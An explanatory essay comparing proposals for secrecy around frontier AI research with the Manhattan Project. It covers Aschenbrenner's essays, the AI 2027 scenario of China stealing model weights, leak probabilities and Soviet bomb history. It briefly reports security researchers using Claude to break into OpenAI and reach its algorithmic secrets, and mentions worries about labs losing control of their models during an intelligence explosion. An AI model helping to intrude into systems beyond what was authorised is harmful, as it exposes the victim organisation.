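# Could government secrecy have preserved a decisive AI lead? The case judged against the atomic bomb

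## What would it mean for secrecy to preserve a decisive lead?

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, ran at full scale from 1942 to 1945 under strict military secrecy. For four years afterwards, no other country had the weapon. Since 2024, some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed that the US government guard the most advanced AI research in the same way, so that no rival state, above all China, could catch up. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI and found disagreement among them about the role of secrecy. Whether secrecy can protect a lead depends on what a rival needs in order to catch up and how much of that anyone can hide.

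### What a bomb takes and what a model takes

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. Each split frees neutrons that can split further nuclei, and in enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium, known as fissile material, this chain reaction grows fast enough to cause an explosion. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb can use, and separating it takes enormous plants because the isotopes are chemically identical. Plutonium forms inside nuclear reactors and can be extracted chemically, which is easier than separating uranium isotopes. A uranium bomb can use a simple design, in which an explosive charge fires one piece of metal into another. Plutonium needs implosion, in which carefully shaped charges squeeze a ball of metal from all sides. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) reports that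 60% of the American money went to Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, 20% to Hanford, which made plutonium, and 4% to Los Alamos, which designed the weapons. Employment peaked at a little over 125,000 people in June 1944. Ord separates "insight", the sudden progress that very talented people can make, from "grind", the steady progress that money and labour can buy. By cost the bomb was nearly all grind, with scientific work of every kind making up 8% of the total. However, he warns that this share understates the difficulty of the science, because no country could have found many more first-rate physicists in time at any price.

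A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached at a given time, such as the models behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Developers make one by training, in which computers adjust an immense set of numbers until the model performs well. Training takes data and compute, meaning a great amount of calculation, which requires many advanced chips. It also takes algorithmic insights, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These range from ideas that can be explained in a sentence or two to tens of thousands of lines of code. Finally, training takes staff, who contribute, among other things, tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice or from colleagues and find hard to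 write down. Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. Here too the physical side is expensive. Anthropic, which makes Claude, spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, more than half its revenue for the period, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

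### Leads, and how they end

A lead is the time between one developer reaching a capability and a rival reaching it. A lead on the bomb is easy to measure, because a bomb either explodes or does not. AI capability rises by degrees, so measuring a lead requires picking a level and timing when each side reaches it. By the time the rival reaches that level, the leader has usually advanced further.

A decisive lead is one long enough to give its holder a military or political advantage that rivals cannot undo. Much of the literature uses a stricter term, "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as superiority sufficient for its holder to "achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sytsma, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, 2026). A lead can fall well short of that and still be decisive in the looser sense. Both terms describe an ability, whether or not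 the holder ever uses it.

A government classifies information by legally restricting it to approved people and penalising disclosure. Compartmentalisation is stricter, giving each of those people only the information their own task requires. Secrecy can exist without either. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) quotes the observation that physicists, not generals or security officers, started atomic secrecy. Before the United States had any bomb programme, Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933, was pressing his colleagues not to publish.

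A diffusion channel is a route by which a capability, or the means of building it, reaches a rival. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) lists leaks, spies, and selling or using a technology in a way that makes it easy to copy. AI has channels of its own, including distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs and so copies part of its ability without access to its weights. Some developers also publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

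When a rival rediscovers an idea independently, nothing passes from the leader that secrecy could intercept. Ord recounts that once the news of fission was out in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "shelf life" for the time an insight stays valuable before someone else finds it or something better replaces it. They put it at weeks for some insights and years for others.

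### A question in two parts

Whether government secrecy could have preserved a decisive AI lead is a counterfactual question, because the leading American developers did not work under classification. For the answer to be yes, secrecy would have had to lengthen the lead, and the longer lead would have had to be decisive. Either could be true without the other. Secrecy might have stretched a lead from four months to eight without changing anything that matters between states. Or a lead of several years might have been decisive, but have lasted that long because of a shortage of chips abroad rather than secrecy.

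How long a lead must be to prove decisive depends on how fast technology is advancing. Kokotajlo argued from military history that during the industrial era a 30-year technological lead would have let one great power defeat the rest of the world. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, he reasoned, the necessary lead shrinks in proportion, to between three years and about four months. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thought that "mere months" could be decisive if AI systems began to improve AI very rapidly.

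In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explained that his earlier argument was mistaken because he had confused a lead counted in hoarded ideas with a lead counted in clock time. He compares two projects that keep all their ideas to themselves to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the gap remains three seconds. If the leader instead finds only 10% of its new ideas in-house and takes the other 90% from public research, that research acts like a wind pushing both cars equally, and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply as they speed up. So the same acceleration that makes a short lead more dangerous also makes leads shorter, unless the leader itself produces a large share of all progress. Classifying one laboratory's work would therefore protect little if everyone else kept publishing, but classifying the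 work of every leading American laboratory would protect more, at least for as long as most of the world's progress happened there.

Sytsma approaches the same problem through economics, simulating a contest between two blocs under thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some runs, imitation and investment close the gap. In others, the leader uses the money and experience gained from its better AI to build still better AI, and a modest head start grows until the follower cannot recover. In the model, rapid self-improvement by AI systems is sufficient for that outcome but not necessary. The simulation assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, so its results are possibilities rather than forecasts. They suggest that no fixed number of months makes a lead decisive, since a six-month lead could be trivial in one economy and permanent in another.

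### A simple model of catching up

Whether secrecy lengthens a lead at all is easier to think about with a formula. Start the clock on the day the leader succeeds. The rival's time to catch up is then

T = D + max(K, M)

where D is the delay before the rival decides to make a serious attempt, K is the time it needs to acquire the knowledge, and M is the time it needs to acquire the material, including the plants that produce it. The rival pursues knowledge and material side by side, so only the longer of the two counts. For a rival that is already at work, each figure covers only what remains to be done.

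Secrecy can lengthen K by keeping designs and methods from the rival. It can also lengthen D by hiding that the project is feasible, which Ord regards as one of the most important secrets of the period in the case of the bomb. A government that did not know whether the work would take years or decades risked losing a fortune on it, and proof that a bomb could be built removed that doubt. The Soviet Union scaled up its programme immediately after Hiroshima. Secrecy does not directly affect M. A state can deny a rival uranium ore by buying it up, or chips by banning their export, but whether this works does not depend on keeping designs secret.

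The figures below are invented and show only how the formula works. "Halved" means the rival gets its knowledge in half the time, for example through spies.

| Case | Decision (years) | Knowledge (years) | Material (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow material | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Slow material, knowledge halved | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Fast material | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Fast material, knowledge halved | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

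If material takes three years, the spies save the rival no time, because its scientists would have been ready a year before the plants anyway. If material takes a year and a half, the same spies save it half a year. In the three-year case, secrecy has to add more than a year to the knowledge path before it delays the rival at all. But hiding the existence proof for an extra year delays the rival's decision, and therefore its arrival, by a year, whatever the other numbers are.

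The main flaw in the formula is that knowledge and material do not really advance in parallel from the start, because a country has to know which plant to build before it can build it. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which uranium and moderator (the substance that slows the neutrons) formed a uniform mixture, and in 1940 they correctly worked out that such a reactor needs enriched uranium. That seemed to put reactors out of reach. Ord reports that they corrected course only in 1943, when espionage showed that the Americans and British were working on reactors with natural uranium, and that year they began building plants for heavy water, one of the possible moderators. The mistake does not explain the whole three years, since the German invasion had also pushed the programme down the list of priorities, but the gap in knowledge did hold back the material.

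To allow for this, we can split the knowledge in two and put the choice of plant before everything else. If that choice takes half a year of the two years needed for knowledge in the slow-material case, the total rises to 1 + 0.5 + 3 = 4.5 years. Spies who halve the time needed for all the knowledge now save a quarter of a year, where before they saved nothing. The saving is small because the invented rival was going to choose correctly anyway, but it could be very large for a rival set on the wrong plant.

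In AI the two paths are also connected because insights reduce the amount of material a developer needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a quarter of the chips it needs would have enough after sixteen months without buying more, provided it learned of each improvement as it came. If secrecy kept those improvements from the rival, it would lengthen the material path too, so the formula understates the effect of secrecy in this case.

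### Where the bomb and the model differ

A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the originals in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, as the owner of a stolen bomb would. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights are useful at once, whereas a stolen insight is useful only to a developer with the compute, data and engineers to apply it. In terms of the formula, stealing the weights skips training entirely, so the thief needs only chips to run the model. Hatz notes that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

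Unlike an atomic bomb, an AI model is also a product that the public can pay to use. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anyone who tries a newly released model can see that its capabilities are achievable, and every answer it gives a customer could be used as training data for distillation.

The Manhattan Project belonged to the US government from the start, whereas the developers of AI are private companies. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes two simultaneous AI races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Competing companies already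 have commercial reasons to hide their best techniques from each other. Government secrecy should therefore be credited only with any delay it would add beyond what the companies' own trade secrecy already causes.

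## What did the advocates of secrecy propose for AI, and what did they predict?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays arguing that American AI laboratories should guard their work as the government guards nuclear secrets. OpenAI had fired him that April. By his account, reported in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts for comments on a safety document, which the company considered a leak. One AI governance expert told Fortune (2025) that the ideas in the essays were not new. But Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had spent two years at OpenAI, thought this was the document "some general or national security person" would read and act on.

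Aschenbrenner expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does complex knowledge work at least as well as people, by about 2027. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, soon after. On that timetable, the laboratories had three or four years to secure themselves against foreign intelligence services.

### Weights and insights

He wanted to protect model weights and algorithmic insights, which he called "algorithmic secrets". He thought that in 2024, stealing the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, would have done little for China without the methods used to build it. He feared the theft of a later model that could do AI research by itself. With that model's weights, China could start its own intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, even if its own research had been far behind. He assumed that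 China would have the machines to do this, because he thought it could build power stations and data centres faster than the United States. Securing weights against a state would take new hardware and years of practice, so he wanted that work to begin at once.

He thought the insights were more urgent to protect because the laboratories were already discovering them. He expected that developers who simply enlarged the models of 2024 would hit a "data wall", where they ran out of good text to train on, and that whatever got past it would be the key to AGI. By his account, thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, staff talked about them at parties in San Francisco, and a Chinese company could hire anyone who knew them.

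He estimated that better algorithms raised compute efficiency by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, which matches the estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. At that rate, two years of progress are equivalent to ten times the compute, and four years to a hundred times. So when he wrote that well-kept secrets "could easily be worth 10x-100x compute", he was in effect assuming that American laboratories would be two to four years ahead in algorithms and that a rival without access to their work would not make the same discoveries independently. He estimated that American export controls on Nvidia's AI chips raised Chinese laboratories' compute costs perhaps threefold, which on his figures equals one year of algorithmic progress.

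Some people doubted that stolen insights would help China much, since using them takes tacit knowledge. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner replied that Chinese developers already knew how to do large training runs, and that someone could explain the additional recipe in a one-hour call. He still thought the secrets could be protected, because trading firms such as Jane Street keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour. He guessed that only dozens of people needed the key details of any one breakthrough at any one laboratory.

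### What he wanted the government to do

Aschenbrenner thought that laboratories could deal with ordinary commercial espionage themselves by copying the habits of secretive hedge funds. If Chinese intelligence made AI its highest priority, however, only a government could hold it off, since only a government can vet staff intensively and imprison those who leak. A security expert had told him that China would probably still get the weights even after a private crash programme. His list for that stage included:

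- data centres with no connection to outside networks and the physical security of a military base, for running models as well as training them
- encryption in the hardware, and extreme scrutiny of the whole hardware supply chain
- a secure room of the kind used for top-secret work (a "SCIF") as the workplace of all research staff
- security clearances, integrity tests, constant monitoring, less freedom to leave, and rigid compartmentalisation
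- approval by more than one person before any code runs, and strict limits on outside software
- repeated test attacks by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, or a similar body

Taken literally, the first item would end public sale of the models inside the data centre, because a data centre with no outside connection cannot answer customers over the internet. Aschenbrenner conceded that security would slow research, perhaps by 10%, but thought the delay was justified. He cited as a precedent the story that a withheld measurement of graphite led the German bomb project to choose the wrong approach.

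In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner went further, writing that security alone made a government AGI project necessary. He expected the government's relationship with the laboratories to resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Allies might join under a pact like the Quebec Agreement, under which Britain and the United States pooled their atomic work. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a critical essay, contrasts his professed faith in the private sector with what it describes as a call for the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history. "Nationalisation" is too strong for the arrangement he thought most likely, though he did not rule it out. He presented the project mainly as a forecast, arguing that Washington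 would step in whether or not anyone liked it.

### Why a year differs from a month

Aschenbrenner argued for a long lead partly on military grounds. He wrote that in the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost 292 people. If superintelligence produced a century of military progress in less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could create a similar gap in technology. Kokotajlo reasoned the same way in 2019, and his later correction also applies to Aschenbrenner's argument. However, Aschenbrenner expected the leading laboratories, which had stopped publishing, to produce nearly all the new ideas.

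A lead of one to two years differs in kind from a lead of one to two months because it leaves time for safety. He imagined that the leader might have to stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure it could still control its systems. A leader two years ahead could do so and remain eighteen months ahead, but one only two months ahead would fall four months behind, so it would probably not pause. A long lead would also leave time to build defences against new weapons, and to offer China a settlement once China could see that it would not win. He thought that even if a lead of months proved decisive, the winner would have had no room for caution.

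### The predictions

Four of his forecasts bear directly on secrecy.

| Prediction | His date | His condition |
|---|---|---|
| "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party) | "in the next 12-24 months", so by June 2026 | Security does not improve |
| "far more divergence ahead" between laboratories, between countries, and between closed and open models, with a few American laboratories "way ahead" | "the next couple years" | The secrets do not leak |
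| Weights will not be secure even against "rogue actors like North Korea" when AGI arrives | About 2027 | Security stays on its 2024 course |
| "some form of government AGI project" | "by 27/28" | None |

The predicted leak is the hardest to check, because a successful theft of ideas leaves few traces and Aschenbrenner never defined a key breakthrough. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a New Yorker profile that counts Chinese spying on AI companies among his predictions that came true. But predicting that spies would target the companies is a much weaker claim than predicting that they would get the breakthroughs. His complaint about poor security has better support from two incidents, though neither is evidence of a leak to China. In September 2026, security researchers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI and reached many of its algorithmic secrets, according to *Trump's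 AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A month later, OpenAI discovered an alleged spy, a Saudi national whom the FBI has since arrested, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

The divergence forecast is hard to refute because it is conditional. Leads stayed at months rather than years, but Aschenbrenner could attribute that to spying, and a critic could attribute it to independent discovery, which secrecy cannot stop.

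Aschenbrenner became an AI investor, with a fund he named after the essays. In the November 2026 profile *After a Record Loss, Leopold Aschenbrenner Is Still Betting Everything on A.I.*, he called 2027 "the last year that anything in modern life still feels a little normal".

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) turned similar fears into a month-by-month scenario. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads a Chinese rival by about six months. Chinese spies have been collecting its insights for years, but the model weights are harder to steal. The spies may get only one chance, so they wait for a model worth stealing. In early 2027 OpenBrain shows the government Agent-2, which triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress. The President's advisers tell him that nationalising the company would "kill the goose that lays the golden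 eggs", and he settles for stricter security terms in its defence contract. In February, before these take effect, China steals the model with help from inside the company. Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team only after the theft.

The scenario's dates were never firm. The forecasters called 2027 their single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. In July 2025 they made their median forecast for a superhuman AI programmer a year and a half later. The theft also occurs in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, where China starts more than six months behind.

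*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) explains why the defenders lose. It uses RAND's scale of security levels, on which SL3 withstands criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, SL4 the standard operations of state intelligence agencies, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Dean expected the leading American company to protect its weights at SL2 until 2026, reach SL3 that year, and reach SL4 only after the theft. He estimated that getting from SL3 to SL5 would take about twelve months of top-priority government effort.

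Insights would take longer to secure than weights, reaching SL5 only in 2028, mainly because they are so small. Dean put the loss that matters at about one kilobyte of a month's most useful insights, compared with two terabytes for the weights. He called this a difference of around a million times, but his figures imply two billion. An employee can memorize a kilobyte. Dean took the Manhattan Project as his starting point and assumed that 0.5% of the people with access to the top secrets were passing them to the other side, as spies or under coercion, and that this would rise to 1% in 2026. With the number of people with access growing from 1,000 to 2,000, the number of leakers would rise from five to twenty.

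He expected compartmentalisation to leave 200 people with access, and then 100, during 2027, but thought the 200 would still probably include a leaker. Aschenbrenner hoped to confine each breakthrough to dozens of people, which seems safer on these numbers, but not safe. If each person independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, a group of fifty has about a 40% chance of containing at least one leaker.

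### Calls and measures in 2026

In November 2024, a congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AI. Two years later, Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center and a new member of OpenAI's board, argued in a private capacity that laboratories should pause algorithmic progress until they could secure their weights and research secrets (interview in Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Otherwise, he warned, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the laboratories could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Aschenbrenner had wanted laboratories to start on security early so that they would never have to choose between waiting and handing their work to China. Christiano thinks they now face that choice and should wait.

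In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic wrote that the task of the United States and its allies is largely to avoid squandering their advantage. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* adds that Chinese developers who copy American models can get round the chip controls and sell comparable capabilities for much less.

The US government introduced some secrecy and control during 2026. In June it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but did not publish it, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #79*. By December the news site Axios was comparing the NSA's oversight of unreleased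 models to "a secret regulatory regime", under which the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*. These controls on testing and release could slow a rival's access to a finished model, but Aschenbrenner's more urgent concern was the research that goes into it.

### Objections to the premise

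Two months after the essays appeared, Kannegieter (2024) attacked their timetable in *AI Timelines and National Security*. He argued that language models could not reason, that good training data might run out, and that nobody knew how to stop models from inventing facts. Much of this now looks wrong. For example, he doubted that AI could take over AI research without reasoning abilities it lacked. But Hashim and colleagues report that by September 2026 Anthropic was saying AI led more than a quarter of the company's research and development.

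Kannegieter's political argument has held up better. He wrote that leaders who believe a struggle for survival will end within three years can justify almost anything to win it, and he cited the Cold War's red scares and domino theory. He argued that nationalising laboratories or shutting out foreign researchers could stifle the collaboration that AI safety needs. He also noted that Aschenbrenner was raising money for a fund that would profit from the same beliefs.

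The essays may also help create the race they describe. Aschenbrenner wrote that the "saving grace" was that China's leaders were probably not yet convinced about AGI. In the catch-up formula, this means that D, the delay before the rival decides to begin, had probably not ended. A public crash programme to beat China would give those leaders a strong reason to begin, so it could shorten D even as its security measures lengthened K, the time needed to acquire the knowledge. Because the programme would merge famous companies, it could not hide its existence as the Manhattan Project tried to do. Aschenbrenner replies that soaring AI revenues and enormous data centres would alert China anyway, in which case an American programme would shorten D only slightly.

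Other critics doubt that there is a decisive lead to protect. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* judges it unlikely that either country will keep an AI lead large enough to spread its values unchallenged for long. Racing for a lead could also make a treaty harder to reach. In a conversation with the researcher Ege Erdil, which Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty. Aschenbrenner thought that no such treaty would hold, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by breaking it. If he is right, a hostile race sacrifices little chance of a lasting treaty, but if a treaty could hold, the race might prevent it.

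## How long did the American atomic monopoly last, and what set its length?

The American atomic monopoly lasted 49 months, longer than the lead of one to three years that Aschenbrenner thought could be decisive in AI. It began on 16 July 1945, when the Manhattan Project exploded the first nuclear device in the Trinity test in New Mexico. It ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

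The length of the lead depends on which milestone is used to measure it. Most of the Soviet dates below come from *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), a study based on Russian publications of the 1990s.

| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader approves exploratory work | October 1941 | September 1942 | About 1 year |
| Full-scale programme begins | 1942 | August 1945 | About 3 years |
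| First reactor runs | 2 December 1942 | 25 December 1946 | 4 years and 3 weeks |
| First bomb test | 16 July 1945 | 29 August 1949 | 4 years and 6 weeks |
| Stockpile reaches about 100 bombs | 1949 | 1953 | About 4 years |

The Soviet program went from one year behind the American program to four years behind between 1942 and 1946, and the gap then hardly changed. The Americans took 31 and a half months from their first reactor to their first explosion, and the Soviets took 32. The similarity is partly luck, since the Soviets had a stolen design to copy but also a ruined economy and little uranium. Still, most of what made the monopoly last four years had happened by the end of 1946.

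The Soviet Union also did not have an arsenal when it first tested a bomb. Shamberg reports that Soviet plants made their first production bombs in 1950 and stored them in pieces. According to Burr (2009), an analyst at the National Security Archive, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951. If the monopoly means that only the United States could drop an atomic bomb on an enemy, it lasted well over five years.

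### From Leningrad to Semipalatinsk

Soviet physicists saw the possibility of a bomb about as early as anyone. In 1939 and 1940, Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich published calculations of the conditions for a chain reaction in uranium. In 1941 they estimated the critical mass, the smallest amount of uranium-235 that could sustain an explosive chain reaction, at ten kilograms. The historian David Holloway, in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), traces their estimate to a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, published in 1940 after wondering whether he should. Peierls and Otto Frisch used the same work in a secret memorandum to tell the British government that a bomb would take kilograms of uranium rather than tons. A British committee then estimated 25 pounds, or about eleven kilograms. By 1941, physicists in two countries had independently used a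 published paper to reach nearly the same number.

Few Soviet scientists expected anything practical to come of this within 15 or 20 years. One veteran of the programme claimed in 1995 that without the German invasion the Soviet army could have had nuclear weapons in a couple of years. Shamberg attributes this claim to patriotism, because before the war the country had neither the uranium nor an industry to process it.

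Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, before Khariton and Zeldovich could publish their estimate, and the work nearly stopped. Igor Kurchatov, who later directed the bomb programme, went to work on protecting ships from magnetic mines. A Soviet agent sent the British committee's report to Moscow that October, but the German army was advancing on the city and nobody acted on it.

On 28 September 1942, Stalin signed an order to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. The wartime State Defence Committee set up a project under Kurchatov in February 1943, but it stayed tiny. In April 1944 his laboratory in Moscow had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. Kurchatov (1946) complained to Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, that the situation remained "completely unsatisfactory" despite improvements in 1943 and 1944. The archive dates the letter to September 1946, but its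 wording fits 1944 better. As late as May 1945, the two men asked Stalin for only about 400 more people for the laboratory.

Stalin expanded the Soviet bomb project two weeks after Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945, he put Beria in charge of a Special Committee with authority over every ministry and created a new agency to run the plants. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense, although some 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens had died in the war and much of the European part of the country was in ruins.

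According to official figures for 1951, which Holloway gave the Nuclear Museum, over 600,000 people worked on the Soviet programme in some way. About 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and over 100,000 were prospecting and mining inside the Soviet Union. More than 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 in the weapons laboratory, enrichment plants and plutonium works. The total is nearly five times the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. However, it dates from two years after the first Soviet test, when the Soviet Union was building an arsenal, and the Americans had not had to send hundreds of thousands of people to look for ore.

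Kurchatov chose plutonium as the quickest route. His experimental reactor, F-1, first ran in Moscow on Christmas Day 1946, with 45 tons of uranium and about 400 tons of graphite. By then, tens of thousands of workers, most of them prisoners, were starting on a complex in the Urals for making plutonium in quantity. Shamberg gives its timetable:

- June 1948: the production reactor reaches full power.
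- January to March 1949: engineers shut it down for major repairs after a series of breakdowns.
- February 1949: the chemical plant delivers its first plutonium solution.
- April 1949: the metal plant makes its first piece of plutonium, weighing 8.7 grams.
- Early August 1949: the metal plant finishes the two hemispheres for the bomb.

The first Soviet atomic bomb exploded on 29 August 1949. Beria and Kurchatov reported a force of at least 10,000 tons of TNT. The speed of the Soviet programme alarmed the Americans, but Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947, and the programme also missed the March 1949 deadline that the government set in 1948.

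### The shortage of uranium

When Stalin began the crash programme, nobody in Moscow knew where the uranium would come from. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor 2021) explains that the state had banned private prospecting, so the search fell to a few scientists, who for decades mainly looked for radium. They rarely got much money because they could not show a practical use for what they found. At the end of 1940 the country had 1.5 tons of uranium. Large searches in 1943 and 1944 found no new deposits, and in the spring of 1945 the secret police counted 430 tons of ore, most of which would have been rock. Some mines were so remote that donkeys and camels carried the ore out over mountain paths.

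General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, was trying to make the uranium shortage permanent. His staff searched tens of thousands of documents to find the world's deposits, and in 1944 the United States and Britain founded the Combined Development Trust to buy up the ore. The Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes how the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account to hide the purchases from Congress. In 1945 the Trust won exclusive rights to the output of Shinkolobwe, a major mine in the Belgian Congo.

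That December, Groves (1945) reported to the Secretary of War that the Trust's countries controlled "97% of the world's uranium output from presently producing countries". Later writers have often turned this into 97% of all known uranium. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, a historian's account of the American forecasts, does so too. But Groves was describing existing mines, and his figures for other deposits were much lower:

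- Of the large lower-grade deposits that companies could develop soon, the British Empire held 60%, all of it in South Africa, and Sweden held 40%.
- Of the large low-grade deposits that might be worth mining in ten years or more if cost did not matter, the Trust's countries held 35%. The other 65% lay in Russia and Argentina.

He told the Secretary that complete control was impossible. He also thought Russia would probably leave its own uranium in the ground "unless costs of production are completely disregarded", but Stalin soon had it mined regardless of cost.

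Groves assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. The Soviets already had about that much. In May 1945 a team that included Khariton had gone to Germany to see what was left of the German bomb project, and found roughly 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Neustadt. American troops had removed about 1,000 tons more from territory due to pass to the Soviets. A plant near Moscow turned the German oxide into metal between June and November 1946, and F-1 started up the following month. Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that the find had saved a year on this first reactor. It probably saved less than a year on the bomb, since engineers had begun designing the production reactor in March 1946 without waiting for F-1, and that reactor needed its own uranium.

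Most of the later supply came from mines in Eastern Europe, especially in the Ore Mountains of Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany. The Soviets did not discover how large those deposits were until 1946. Shamberg's figures, in tons of uranium, show how heavily the programme relied on territory the Red Army had occupied.

| Year | Main Soviet mining combine | Eastern Europe | Share from Eastern Europe |
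|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 66 | 209 | 76% |
| 1948 | 136 | 447 | 77% |
| 1949 | 200 | 979 | 83% |
| 1950 | 258 | 1,623 | 86% |

The Trust had no control over any of this ore. Its purchases kept the Soviets from buying good ore abroad, and Gordin judges that this hampered them significantly. But the Soviets had hardly looked for uranium at home before the war, so they would have begun short of it even without Groves's efforts. Uranium also turned out to be fairly common, and nobody had searched for it very hard.

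### Knowledge or material?

In the catch-up formula, T = D + max(K, M), T is measured from the Trinity test. D, the delay before the rival commits itself, was five weeks, because Stalin launched his crash programme on 20 August. M, the time needed for the material, ran from then until the plutonium hemispheres were ready in early August 1949, just under four years. K, the time needed for the knowledge, is harder to determine. Shamberg reports that Soviet designers had solved every design problem by January 1949, which would make K about three years and five months. But they kept testing components until August, so the design was ready at most seven months before the plutonium.

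Producing the material therefore took longer than working out the design, but not by much. Unlike in the invented example with slow material, the scientists did not wait years for the plants. If the design had taken even one more year, it would have delayed the test. Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two, so better American secrecy might have lengthened the monopoly by some months.

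By August 1945, Stalin had known for nearly three years that the Americans were working on a bomb, but had given Kurchatov only a small laboratory. The destruction of Hiroshima immediately changed his priorities, and secrecy about designs could not have hidden the attack.

### Why the forecasters expected more time

Between 1945 and 1949, American generals, scientists and intelligence officers predicted when the monopoly would end. Gordin collected their forecasts, and the table adds the CIA's from *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005). Each error is the difference between the predicted and actual calendar years.

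| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Implied year | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace | 1952–55 | 3 to 6 years late |
| Groves | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years | 1950–65 | 1 to 16 years late |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 | 2 years late |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if in complete secrecy | 1960–65 | 11 to 16 years late |
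| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 | 2 years late |
| CIA | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 | 1950–53 | 1 to 4 years late |
| Arthur Compton | May 1948 | At least 4 years, perhaps not before 1970 | 1952 or later | At least 3 years late |
| CIA | July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953 | 1953 | 4 years late |

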